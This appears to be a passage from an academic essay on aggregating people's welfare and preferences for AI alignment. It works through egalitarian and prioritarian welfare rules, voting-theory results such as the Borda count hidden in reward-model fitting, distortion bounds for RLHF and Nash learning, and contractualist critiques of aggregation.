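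Temkin separates his view from the prioritarians' by varying everyone else's situation. The sisters could be the best off among millions of people, the worst off, or at opposite ends, with Andrea at the top and Becky at the bottom. Prioritarians must say that a find for Becky is worth the same in all three cases. Temkin thinks it is worth more when she is at the bottom. He also thinks that a find for Andrea is worth more when both sisters are at the bottom, and that the case for favouring Becky over Andrea is strongest when they are at opposite ends. Temkin accepts that some people don't share these judgments, but anyone who does has a reason to reject separability, because the sisters' own situations are the same in all three cases.

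A separable rule can also fail to narrow gaps in practice. In *Fair Influence Maximization*, Rahmattalabi, Jabbari and colleagues (2020) studied health programmes that recruit a few people to spread information through a social network. They maximised a sum of powers or logarithms of the fraction of each community that the information reached. Because information spreads between communities, the gap between the best-served and worst-served communities could widen even under a rule designed to be averse to inequality.

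### Three rules

A rank-weighted sum orders people from worst off to best off, multiplies each person's level by a weight that depends on their position, and adds the results. If the weights never increase from worst off to best off, d'Aspremont and Gevers place the rule in the generalised Gini family. Equal weights give the plain sum, and putting all the weight on the worst-off person gives maximin.

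Another approach is to take the average level and subtract a multiple of the standard deviation, which measures how far people's levels typically are from the average. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) defines a rule of this kind, called risk-adjusted welfare, for choosing among an AI system's responses.

The table applies these rules to x = (2, 14, c) and y = (6, 7, c).

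| Rule | c = 1 | c = 20 | Pareto principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-weighted sum, weights 3, 2, 1 | y, 22 to 21 | x, 54 to 52 | Keeps the strong form |
| Maximin | Tie, 1 to 1 | y, 6 to 2 | Keeps only the weak form |
| Mean minus half the standard deviation | y, 3.35 to 2.71 | x, 8.26 to 7.81 | Fails in groups of six or more |

Under the rank-weighted sum, Person 3 affects the result by changing the other two people's ranks. When c is 1, Person 3 is the worst off and has a weight of 3. Person 1's gain of 4 in moving to y has a weight of 2 and counts for 8, while Person 2's loss of 7 has a weight of 1 and counts for 7, so y wins. When c is 20, Person 3 is the best off and the other two each drop one rank. Person 1's gain now counts for 12 and Person 2's loss for 14, so x wins. The result switches from y to x at c = 12.

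With three people, the weights 3, 2 and 1 give the same score as doubling the total and subtracting the gap between the highest and lowest levels, which shows the concern for equality directly. Moving from x to y lowers the total by 3, which takes 6 points off the score. When c is 1, the move also narrows the gap from 13 to 6, which adds 7 points. When c is 20, Person 3 stays at the top, so the gap narrows only from 18 to 14, which adds 4.

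Rank weights also reproduce Temkin's judgments about the sisters. Suppose there are only two other people, and the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1, from the worst off to the best off. If the sisters are the two best off, a small gain has a weight of 2 for Becky and 1 for Andrea. The weights are 4 and 3 if they are the two worst off, and 4 and 1 if Becky is the worst off and Andrea the best off.

A rank-weighted sum satisfies the strong Pareto principle if all its weights are positive. When somebody gains and nobody loses, no position in the sorted list falls and at least one rises, so the score rises. A rule built on the Gini index can satisfy the principle too. In the earlier example, the designer minimised the index and so chose (5, 5) over (6, 10). If the designer instead multiplies the average by one minus the index, (5, 5) scores 5 and (6, 10) scores 7, so (6, 10) wins. This product is a rank-weighted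 sum. For two people, its weights are in the ratio 3 to 1, with the larger weight on the worse-off person.

Maximin satisfies just the weak form of the Pareto principle because it depends only on the welfare of the worst-off person. If Person 3 stays at 1 while Persons 1 and 2 go from 2 and 14 to 50 and 60, maximin ranks the two outcomes equally.

A rule that subtracts the standard deviation from the average can violate the Pareto principle. If (1, 1, 1) becomes (1, 1, 4), nobody loses and the average rises from 1 to 2, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 1.41, so the score falls from 1 to 0.59. The rule also violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires a higher score only when everyone gains. Everyone is better off under (1.1, 1.1, 4) than under (1, 1, 1), but it scores only about 0.70.

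Subtracting half a standard deviation avoids this problem in a group of three, but not always in groups of six or more. If the rule subtracts α standard deviations, a small gain for one person lowers the score whenever that person is more than 1/α standard deviations above the average. In a group of n people, nobody can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above it. When α is one half, the threshold is 2 standard deviations, which nobody in a group of three can exceed but someone in a group of six can. To guarantee the Pareto principle for a million users whatever their utilities, α could be no more than about 0.001, and the rule would then hardly differ from the plain average. Ge and colleagues allow any α of zero or more, so whether their rule satisfies the Pareto principle depends on the α a developer chooses and on how people's utilities vary.

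Giving up separability doesn't require giving up the Pareto principle when outcomes are certain, since the rank-weighted sum satisfies the strong form of the principle. For lotteries, Harsanyi's theorem shows that no view can combine Pareto indifference, expected-utility theory for the group, and a concern for the whole distribution.

### People with nothing at stake

The objection about a Person 3 who died a century ago applies to the rank-weighted sum. Under the weights 3, 2 and 1, learning that this person had a welfare of 13 instead of 11 changes the choice from y to x.

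An egalitarian can reply that Person 1's complaint is about being worse off than others, so its strength depends on how the others are doing. Person 3 has no stake in the choice but is still one of the people to whom Person 1 is compared. This reply seems right, though limited, and Temkin's three scenarios support it.

But it doesn't justify this reversal. When c is 20, the rule picks x even though Person 1 is the worst off of the three under x. Person 3's move to the top raises Person 1's weight from 2 to 3 and Person 2's from 1 to 2, so both their claims get stronger, but Person 2's gains proportionally more. An egalitarian who dislikes this result can use the weights 4, 2 and 1, which favor y in both cases. If each weight is half the one before, a bystander can change the result only by being better off than one of the other two and worse off than the other. The objection therefore has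 more force against some non-separable rules than others.

Under this reply, it also matters who belongs to the group. If we leave Person 3 out and use weights of 2 and 1 for the other two, y wins by 19 to 18. If we include a Person 3 with a welfare of 20 and use weights of 3, 2 and 1, x wins. A developer using such a rule would have to decide whether the group is its users, a country or everyone alive. Temkin's account does not quickly settle the question, since he thinks egalitarians can condemn inequalities between clan leaders and their followers in the distant past.

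Temkin also thinks that welfare levels leave out some of what matters. The three rules treat a gap that results from bad luck the same as one that results from a free choice. He also argues that there are many plausible measures of inequality. One of them adds up everyone's distance from the median, so it doesn't matter which of two people above the median receives a given benefit. We should therefore treat each formula as representing only some egalitarian concerns.

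### Levelling down

Suppose half of a population is blind, and blinding the other half would make everyone equal without helping anyone. If equality is valuable in itself, doing so would be better in at least one respect. Many people find that abominable and conclude that equality is not valuable in itself. Philosophers call this the levelling down objection.

Rank-weighted sums with positive weights never favour a change overall if it lowers some people's welfare and raises no one's. Neither do maximin and leximin, as d'Aspremont and Gevers point out, although maximin can be indifferent. Subtracting a full standard deviation from the mean can favour such a change, as with the move from (1, 1, 4) to (1, 1, 1). Rahmattalabi and colleagues equate the levelling-down objection with the strong Pareto principle, which they call monotonicity.

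The philosophical objection is stronger than that, because it denies that levelling down is better in *any* respect. Under the weights 3, 2 and 1, moving from (1, 1, 4) to (1, 1, 1) gains 3 points for a narrower gap but loses 6 points for a lower total. The change lowers the overall score, even though the narrower gap counts as an improvement. Temkin accepts this kind of verdict in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*. He thinks that a world in which only some people are blind is worse in one respect than a world in which everyone is, but that it would still be wrong to blind anyone. He adds that pursuing only freedom or only utility would also have terrible results, and we don't conclude that they are worthless.

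Temkin traces the objection to a principle he calls the Slogan, which holds that an outcome can't be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for somebody in some respect. He thinks the Pareto principle gets much of its appeal from the same idea. His main counterexample is an afterlife where sinners fare better than saints, although the saints do as well as they would if everyone got what they deserved. Most people think this is bad in some respect, even though it is worse for nobody.

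Broome replied that suffering an injustice is itself bad for the saints. Temkin doubts this, since the saints might know nothing about the sinners or might be happy for them. He also describes a world of only sinners, who all live far better than they deserve. Broome sees no injustice there, because he thinks retributive justice concerns how people fare relative to one another. Temkin thinks it also concerns absolute levels, as when a punishment is too harsh for the crime.

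*Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan* (Ramsay, 2005) defends the Slogan and argues that the values of freedom, autonomy, virtue and rights can all be understood through their effects on people. Temkin's earlier paper answers this type of defence. If we count injustice as a harm to its victims, an egalitarian can count inequality as a harm too, and the Slogan no longer rules out valuing equality.

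Temkin's case for rejecting the Slogan is persuasive if we share his intuition about the saints. It mainly removes a reason for thinking that equality couldn't matter, but doesn't establish that it does, because someone could care about desert and not about equality. Prioritarians also have less of an advantage here than they might expect. They see nothing good in levelling down, but Temkin, drawing on Ingmar Persson, points out that they count the same benefit for more when it goes to the worse off, so they too let the value of an outcome depend on more than how much people benefit.

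### Protecting the worst off in large groups

Maximin never favours levelling down, but it allows any loss to everyone else for the slightest gain to the worst off. Rahmattalabi and colleagues note that a health programme following maximin might reach far fewer people overall if one community has few connections. Plain sums have the opposite problem. T. M. Scanlon imagines that Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, getting extremely painful electric shocks, and that rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching, but a plain sum would favour leaving him there if enough viewers each lost a little.

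In *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, Sakamoto (2023) asks whether one rule can avoid both extremes. The conditions below use fixed amounts of welfare that must work for groups of every size.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Minimal non-aggregation | A large enough gain for the worst-off person, who stays poor, outweighs small enough losses for any number of the richest people, who stay rich |
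| Quantitative aggregation | Large enough gains for some fixed number of people outweigh a small loss for one person |
| Ratio aggregation | Large enough gains for some fixed fraction of the population outweigh a small loss for one person |
| Replication invariance | Making the same number of copies of everyone doesn't change how two outcomes compare |

"Outweighs" here means the result is at least as good as before. Sakamoto proves that no transitive ranking, even one that leaves some outcomes unranked, satisfies all three of the weak Pareto principle, minimal non-aggregation and quantitative aggregation.

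Suppose one person has a welfare level of 0 and 48 people are at 100. Suppose also that a gain of 5 for the poor person outweighs a loss of 1 for every rich person, and that gains of 2 for any three people outweigh a loss of 1 for one person. Three changes of the first kind bring the poor person to 15 and the rich to 97. If the rich are then divided into sixteen groups of three, and each group in turn gains 2 while the poor person loses 1, the poor person ends at −1 and the rich at 99. Each step was at least as good as staying put, so the final outcome must be at least as good as the original one, yet everyone is worse off by 1.

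Ratio aggregation is easier to satisfy because the number of people who must gain grows with the population. Sakamoto shows that it is compatible with minimal non-aggregation, anonymity, the strong Pareto principle and the transfer principle. An earlier theorem by Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden implies that adding replication invariance makes the conditions inconsistent again. Sakamoto explains that, under replication invariance, one poor person's effect on the group's score shrinks towards zero as the population grows. The rule can then prevent everyone else from outweighing that person only by giving the poor absolute priority, which is incompatible with aggregation.

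A stronger version of non-aggregation drops the requirement that the gainer be poor and the losers rich. It requires that any gain to one person outweigh some smaller loss, however many people bear it, as long as they all remain better off than the gainer. Together with anonymity, the strong Pareto principle and replication invariance, this implies leximin.

A condition that seems only to forbid sacrificing someone for trivial benefits ends up giving absolute priority to the worse off, because tiny losses accumulate. Suppose a gain of 1 for a poor person outweighs losses of 0.01 for any number of richer people. Now suppose the population is copied 500 times, and each of the 500 copies of the poor person gains 1 in turn. Every richer person loses 0.01 each time, or 5 in total. Replication invariance then implies that, in the original population, a gain of 1 for the poor person outweighs a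 loss of 5 for everyone richer. With more copies, the loss can be larger.

Rank-weighted sums face the same dilemma. If we extend the weights 3, 2 and 1 to twelve people, the worst-off person has a weight of 12 and the other eleven have weights that add up to 66. A gain of 5 for the worst off then counts for 60, while a loss of 1 for each of the others counts for 66. However large the gain and however small the loss to each of the others, the losses outweigh the gain once the group is large enough.

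Dividing the weight by a constant at each step up the ranking can preserve the protection, but it gives almost everyone else very little weight. Sakamoto gives an example in which each weight is the previous one divided by 1.01 and the rule adds up weighted square roots of welfare. In a population of a million, this rule ranks having everyone at 100 above having one person at 90, 999 people at 100 and the remaining 999,000 at 300.

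Sakamoto's own compromise gives up replication invariance. For a population of n people and a poverty line θ, it scores an outcome as

λ × (sum of uᵢ − θ over everyone below the line) + (1 − λ) × (average of all the uᵢ)

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and can change with n. The first part is a total, so a poor person's shortfall doesn't fade away as the population grows. For any given population this rule is separable. With θ = 5 and λ = 1/2, for example, it ranks y above x by 1 point for every c. So the impossibility results don't favour non-separable rules over separable ones, although Sakamoto notes that replacing the average with a rank-weighted sum would add a concern for relative inequality.

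The compromise can still permit terrible sacrifices. With θ = 0 and λ = 0.2, it allows one person in a huge population to fall from 0 to −100 so that everyone else can rise from 100 to 200. Sakamoto finds this unacceptable and suggests limiting how much any person's welfare can add to the average. But he acknowledges that large gains for people above a certain level would then count for almost nothing.

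## Voting rules, and the rule hidden in preference training

Almost every rule in the last two sections needs numbers that are comparable between people, which annotation projects rarely supply. A voting rule needs only rankings. Under the voting approach, a developer should ask people to rank an AI system's possible responses, combine the rankings, and judge the method of combining them by axioms, which are general properties such as following unanimous preferences.

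Conitzer and colleagues set out this programme in 2024. They expect it to produce fairer systems that more people accept, and they warn that developers who improvise will repeat mistakes that voting theorists understood long ago. They would also accept ratings or written comments as input, but most voting theory is about rankings, and the pairwise choices that developers already collect are partial rankings. According to the 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues, theorists now know which voting rule the standard training method resembles, and they have proved several of its faults and proposed repairs. Most of these results are theorems about idealised versions of training.

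### Arrow's theorem and twenty-three voters

With three or more options, only a dictatorship meets all of Arrow's conditions, so every practical voting rule violates at least one of them. Conitzer and colleagues say the usual lesson is to weaken independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the group's choice between two options must depend only on how people rank those two. Rules that keep this condition tend to leave power with an oligarchy or with people who hold vetoes.

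They give an example with 23 voters. Suppose that A, B and C are three responses to the same prompt.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives a response 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates the response with the fewest first places, which is C, and then A beats B by 12 to 11. A third rule, ranked pairs, starts from the majority on each pair. These majorities form a cycle, since 12 voters prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer C to A. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest majority, A's win over B, so B wins.

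All three rules violate independence. The Borda count ranks C above B, but without A it would rank B above C, because most voters prefer B to C. Removing B would change the instant-runoff winner from A to C, and removing C would change the ranked-pairs winner from B to A.

The table adds two rules that come up below. Copeland's rule counts how many majority contests each response wins, and a maximal lottery picks a response at random with carefully chosen probabilities.

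| Rule | Result | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | C, B, A | Independence |
| Instant runoff | A, B, C | Independence |
| Ranked pairs | B, C, A | Independence |
| Copeland | Three-way tie | Independence |
| Majority vote on each pair | Cycle | A ranking without cycles |
| Maximal lottery | B 64%, A 27%, C 9% | A ranking: it gives only probabilities |

### The Borda count inside a reward model

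A developer who fits a reward model has in effect already chosen a rule from this table. Suppose the developer has enough comparisons to know exactly how often each response beats each other one, the model can give each response any score, and both responses in each comparison are drawn independently from the same pool. A response's Borda score is then its chance of beating a random draw from the pool, counting a draw of itself as half a win. When the pool contains A, B and C in equal numbers, this gives the same order as counting points.

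If a response wins more often than its score r predicts, raising the score improves the Bradley–Terry fit, and if it wins less often, lowering the score does. At the best fit, the predicted and actual win rates must therefore be equal for every response y:

average over z of 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))) = Borda(y)

The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

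For the 23 voters, the fitted scores are about 0.12 for C, 0.06 for B and −0.17 for A. These scores predict that C beats B 51 percent of the time and B beats A 56 percent of the time, but the true figures are 43 and 48 percent. The model gets two of the three majorities backwards because no set of scores can represent a cycle.

In the ideal case, the final stage of training multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor that grows with its score. The responses with the highest Borda scores therefore gain the most proportionally, but a response the original model almost never produced can remain rare. Real reward models also have to score responses nobody compared, and *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* shows that Bradley–Terry models can then violate basic axioms.

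The Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable. Suppose ten annotators rank three answers to a contested moral question. One answer takes a side, one explains both sides, and one declines to discuss it. Six annotators prefer them in that order. The other four like the balanced answer best and the one-sided answer least. The balanced answer wins with 14 points to the one-sided answer's 12, although six of the ten annotators rank the one-sided answer first.

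This result seems reasonable for an assistant that has to serve all ten people, since nobody ranks the balanced answer last. But Halpern and colleagues note the classic criticism that the Borda count can favour bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

The result changes if the developer first replaces the votes on each pair with a single majority label, a common step that looks like removing noise from the data. The fitted model then follows Copeland's rule. The one-sided answer wins both of its contests by 6 to 4, so it comes first and the model learns to give it.

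### Near-duplicate responses

When a developer samples many responses from a language model, several are often the same answer in different words. These duplicates can change the winner under the Borda count. Suppose the 23 voters also see a paraphrase of C and rank it equal to C. A Borda total is the number of pairwise wins, with a tie counting as half a win, so C gains 11.5 from the contest with its paraphrase and reaches 36.5. B beats the paraphrase 13 times and reaches 37. B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C.

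Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Ariel Procaccia and others. It represents responses as points in a space and weights each one by the share of the space closer to it than to any other response. The fit then weights each comparison by the product of the two responses' weights. If A, B and C started with equal weights, C and its paraphrase would share C's original weight, and C would win again.

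The repair comes with a proof that adding a near-duplicate barely changes anyone's score, provided people's preferences change smoothly across the space. The designer still has to decide how to measure distance. Two responses that differ only by the word "not" might be close on one measure and far apart on another.

### Lotteries for cycles

A reward model has to break a majority cycle somewhere, because its scores always rank the responses. A maximal lottery avoids this by choosing a response at random. Its probabilities are set so that if we draw one response from it and another from any other lottery, a random annotator is at least as likely to prefer the first as the second. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a lottery exists.

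In a cycle of three responses, each response's probability is proportional to the majority margin between the other two. The margins for the 23 voters are 1 for A over B, 3 for B over C, and 7 for C over A. The lottery therefore gives A a probability of 3/11, B 7/11, and C, the Borda winner, only 1/11. Against a rival that always produces A, B loses by a margin of 1 with probability 7/11 and C wins by a margin of 7 with probability 1/11, so the lottery's expected margin is zero.

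Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to training. The developer fits a model that predicts which of two responses people prefer, instead of one that scores each response separately. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that people are predicted to prefer over those from other versions of the same model. As in RLHF, a penalty keeps the language model close to the original.

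Conitzer and colleagues give a separate reason to randomise: a system that always gives the same answer to a controversial question will leave out considerations from one side. They also suggest rules that pick several responses at once, which a system could present as a list. Maximal lotteries give minorities only limited help, because they always choose a response that beats every other by a majority. In the example with ten annotators, the lottery always gives the one-sided answer that four of them like least, whereas population-proportional training would try to reflect the size of each group.

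Exact copies of a response don't affect a maximal lottery, but near-copies can, however small the difference. Nash learning therefore doesn't entirely avoid the problem of paraphrases.

### Merging two groups of voters

In voting theory, the closest counterpart to separability of individuals is consistency, which concerns merging groups. Suppose two groups vote separately and at least one option wins in both. A rule is consistent if the winners of the combined vote are exactly the options that won in both groups. For example, if a developer surveys two countries and each favours the same refusal policy, pooling the answers should produce that policy too.

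The Borda count is consistent because points add up. If C has the most points in both groups, it has the most in total. The same is true of any positional scoring rule, which awards a fixed number of points for each place in a ranking. In 1975, H. Peyton Young proved that these are essentially the only consistent rules that treat all voters alike, treat all options alike, and always let a large enough group outweigh a small one. Like the additive theorem for welfare functions, his theorem starts from the idea that some people should drop out of a comparison and concludes that the rule must be a sum across people.

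Under a consistent rule, a group that is tied between all the options doesn't affect the result when it joins another group. Copeland's rule violates this. Under Copeland, the 23 voters are in a three-way tie. In a second group of five people, three rank A first, C second and B last, and two rank C first, A second and B last. A beats C by 3 to 2 and B by 5 to 0, so A wins. When the groups merge, C beats A by 17 to 11 and B by 15 to 13, so C wins. Adding the tied group has changed the winner from A to C. A developer who replaces votes with majority labels has the same problem.

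Maximal lotteries pass a slightly weaker test. The majority margins in a merged group are the sums of the margins in the two original groups, so a lottery that at least breaks even against every rival in both groups also does so in the merged group. Other lotteries may now do equally well. Young's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers rules that choose options, not probabilities.

### How much welfare comparisons can lose

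In the example from the earlier sections, Person 1 prefers y, Person 2 prefers x, and Person 3 is indifferent. Given only these rankings, every rule in this section ties x and y. Person 3's level c makes no difference, as separability requires. But the sizes of the gains and losses make no difference either, even though Person 2 loses 7 from a move to y and Person 1 gains only 4.

Real choices contain a little more information, because people choose less predictably when they care less. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person picks A over B with probability

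1 / (1 + e^(−η(u(A) − u(B))))

where η measures how sharply choices follow utilities. If we divide the numbers in the example by 20 and set η to 10, x gets 53 percent of the picks, because Person 2 is more reliable than Person 1. If η is 100, both are almost perfectly reliable and the tie returns. So annotators who sometimes choose the option they like less reveal something about how strongly people feel, which perfectly consistent annotators would hide.

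Distortion measures how much average utility a rule can lose because it uses only comparisons. It is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility that the rule achieves. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) notes that, with noiseless choices and no assumptions about utilities, no deterministic rule has finite distortion, and the best randomised rule for many voters picks an option uniformly at random. The paper gets better bounds by assuming that utilities depend on a fixed set of features, and adding duplicate options doesn't worsen these bounds.

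Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study noisy choices instead. They prove that if each person makes a single comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

which is close to η/2 when η is large.

The proof uses a population in which any two responses are equally likely to win when compared. In one example, η is 10, and 4.8 percent of people value response a at 1 and everything else at 0. Everyone else values a at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The minority almost always picks a, and the majority picks it slightly less than half the time. This balances out, so a wins half of its comparisons, like every other response. But its average utility is about 0.048, compared with about 0.0095 for each of the others. A rule that uses only the comparison results can't identify a, and if there are many responses it is unlikely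 to pick a by chance. It therefore gets about a fifth of the available utility.

The loss arises because the chance of picking a response doesn't grow in proportion to how much someone prefers it. Many weak preferences can therefore cancel out a few strong ones, even when the strong ones involve more total utility.

Nash learning achieves this lower bound. Its policy wins at least half the time against every rival, including the policy with the highest average utility, and Gölz and colleagues show that this limits how much better that policy can be. The argument for the Borda count has to compare two responses through their results against all the others, so the same factor applies twice.

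| η | Chance of picking an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, RLHF chooses the Borda winner, so its distortion has the same bounds: at least about η for large η, and at most of order η². Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same distortion in this analysis. So do leaderboards that rank language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes.

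Gölz and colleagues also found a much worse result for RLHF when the model must stay close to the original. In their example, most people love response c, but the original model almost never produces it. Most people also mildly like a and get nothing from b, which a tiny minority loves. Almost every comparison includes c, so the scores of a and b depend on how often each beats c, and the minority's votes put b ahead of a. The model can't move far enough from the original to produce c regularly, so training pushes it towards b. The average utility of a can exceed that of b by a factor that grows exponentially with η. Nash learning keeps its guarantee in this setting.

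Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the distribution of responses that annotators compare and the distribution of the original model's output. They analyse a version of RLHF that clips rewards. In a representative case, its distortion is of order ηB, ignoring logarithmic factors, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. If the distributions match, a case the earlier paper had left open, the distortion is of order η. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers.

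The reply makes the exponential example much less alarming. A developer who collects comparisons of the model's own responses should be close to the matching case, while one who reuses comparisons of other models' responses may not be. The summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss from a mismatch as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Nash learning's guarantee is still about twice as good when η is large, because RLHF's lower bound of about η applies even when the distributions match. The reply's upper bounds also depend on clipping, so they don't rule out the exponential example for RLHF without clipping.

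These results all concern the worst case, and they don't give a value of η for real annotators. If η is about 1, the Borda count can lose at most 15 percent of the available utility, so the choice of method hardly matters on this measure. Distortion also assumes that everyone's utility fits on a common scale from 0 to 1 and that the average is what matters. People who prefer voting rules because they don't trust comparisons of utility between people have little reason to judge methods by distortion.

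A developer can also lose less utility by giving different users different responses. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) considers systems that have some information about each user, such as their settings. If half the users value only the first of two responses and half value only the second, any policy that treats all users alike achieves an average utility of 0.5, but a system that can distinguish the groups can achieve 1.

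However, groups overlap. One user may belong to several groups but can receive only one policy, and learning a separate policy for every combination of groups would leave too little data for each. Brodkey and colleagues give a method that matches the best possible distortion bound in every group at once, with one comparison per user. They tested it on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. This is encouraging, but four coffees are a much easier case than a language model's responses. The method also reduces the need for a shared standard but doesn't determine what that standard should be.

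### The best scoring rule for each welfare function

Worst cases can be unrepresentative, so it also helps to compare voting rules by their average performance. In *Optimal Voting*, Armstrong and Mattei (2026) identify the rule that does best on average for the power means, the family that runs from the plain sum through the Nash product towards maximin. They assume that voters' utilities are independent of one another and that, before anyone votes, every option is equally likely to be good. With many voters, the best rule is then a positional scoring rule, where the points for each place equal the average contribution that a voter's option in that place makes to the group's score.

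Suppose each voter's utilities for three responses are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A voter's first, second and third choices then have average utilities of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. These are evenly spaced, so the best rule for the plain sum is the Borda count. For the Nash product, we average the logarithms of the utilities, which gives −1/3, −5/6 and −11/6. The drop from second to third place is twice as large as the drop from first to second. The table shows the results for the 23 voters, with the points rescaled to run from 1 to 0.

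| Aim | Points for first, second and third | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-off person's utility | 1, 0, 0 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Sum of utilities | 1, 1/2, 0 | 10 | 12 | 12.5 |
| Nash product | 1, 2/3, 0 | 10.7 | 13 | 14.7 |
| Worst-off person's utility | 1, 1, 0 | 12 | 15 | 19 |

The first row is plurality voting, which counts only first places. The last row is veto, which counts only last places. Veto is the limit as the power mean approaches maximin, provided that utilities can't come arbitrarily close to zero. As concern for the worst off increases, being anyone's last choice counts more against a response, and C's lead over B grows.

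This result justifies the Borda count more clearly than its accidental role in reward models does, but only for someone who wants to maximise the plain sum of utilities. It also relies on strong assumptions, including independence between voters, which Armstrong and Mattei acknowledge is unrealistic. Under these assumptions, all options have nearly the same average utility when there are many voters, so the gain from choosing the right rule shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of voters.

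In simulations with 100 voters and 20 options, no standard rule did nearly as well as the best rule in every setting. When Armstrong and Mattei placed voters and options in a space and let utility fall with the distance between them, the best points often had quite different shapes from those their theorem gives. In one version of this model, the Borda count did almost as well as the best rule, whichever power mean they used.

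They also considered rules that choose a response with probability proportional to its points. Under their assumptions, the best of these rules gives points only for first place, which amounts to picking a voter at random and choosing that person's favorite response. In the simulations, it produced much less welfare than the deterministic rules.

Pairwise win rates are enough to compute the Borda count but not the other rules in the table. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Every pair is tied, with one vote each way. Every pair is also tied if the rankings are B, A, C and C, A, B, but A, which was first once, is now never first, and B, which was never last, is now last once. Because the win rates are the same in both cases, they can't show how often each response is ranked last.

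## The view that agreement should replace aggregation

Using any of the rules so far means assuming that preferences are the right thing to combine. Critics think an AI system should instead follow standards that the people it affects have accepted, or would accept under fair conditions. Many draw on contractualism, a family of moral theories that base moral rules on what people could agree to or could not reasonably reject. These critics point out that people who would rank an assistant's responses very differently might still agree that it shouldn't help one user harass another.

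### Decisions that come before the formula

One argument against aggregation doesn't depend on contractualism. Social choice theorists have mostly studied formulas for combining people's views, but anyone who aggregates values must first decide whom to consult and how to measure their views. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020) argues that these decisions can determine the result before any formula is applied.

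Baum's main example is a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its occupants. People outside the car, who bear the pollution, then have no say. Even the occupants' views are hard to determine. An environmentalist who drives fast would give one answer through her driving and another on a questionnaire, and a developer could defend either as her true view.

The way researchers measure people's preferences can greatly affect the results. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses, which found rates from −6 percent to infinity. At a negative rate, the future matters more than the present, and at an infinite rate it doesn't matter at all. Some of the variation reflects what people were valuing, such as money or health, but Baum attributes much of it to how researchers measured the rates. Two developers could therefore consult the same people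 and apply the same welfare function, but build systems that treat the future in opposite ways because they measured preferences differently.

A developer can't leave these decisions to the process, because the process can't start until someone has made them. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which in the United States and elsewhere began with a vote among men. He concludes that consulting society can reduce the extent to which designers impose their own ethics, but can't stop them from imposing some.

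This is a good objection to the idea that aggregation is neutral, but it applies to agreement too, because somebody has to decide who is a party to the agreement and what counts as accepting it. Baum doesn't recommend contractualism. He thinks that whether a system counts future generations, for example, can matter more than whether its values come from society or from its designers.

### Standards for a role

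In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to using preferences as the target of alignment. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences vary with context and change over time. People also find some options incomparable, in which case no single utility number represents what they want. If someone's preferences change because they adopt a new way of life or adapt to an addictive environment, the later preferences needn't be better informed than the earlier ones, so we need some other standard to decide which an AI system should serve.

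Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think the data in RLHF usually aren't preferences in the ordinary sense, since an annotator might personally prefer the response that does worse on the developer's criterion. On this reading, annotators' choices are evidence about a standard the developer wants the model to learn, and there is no general reason to weight them equally.

For example, suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Adding up the answers is a reasonable way to measure enjoyment but a poor way to decide whether the model should generate the stories, because it leaves out the copyright holders, who might deserve a veto. Similarly, if most annotators don't recognise antisemitic tropes, a majority vote will teach the model that the tropes are harmless. A developer might do better to rely on the people such content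 targets, who often know more about its effects.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose aligning each system with standards appropriate to its role, negotiated by the people with a stake in it. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, who respects the user's values, doesn't pretend to know which of two incomparable options is better, and may refuse to harm others. The assistant still has to learn what each user wants, but the standards determine how it acts on that knowledge. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) proposes a "law-first" approach, which has the advantage that societies already have laws and procedures for changing them.

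This position leaves some room for aggregation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish the procedure a developer uses from the standard that makes its result right. They would allow a procedure that gives extra weight to the worst off if it served the standard better, but they reject treating the aggregate as the final goal.

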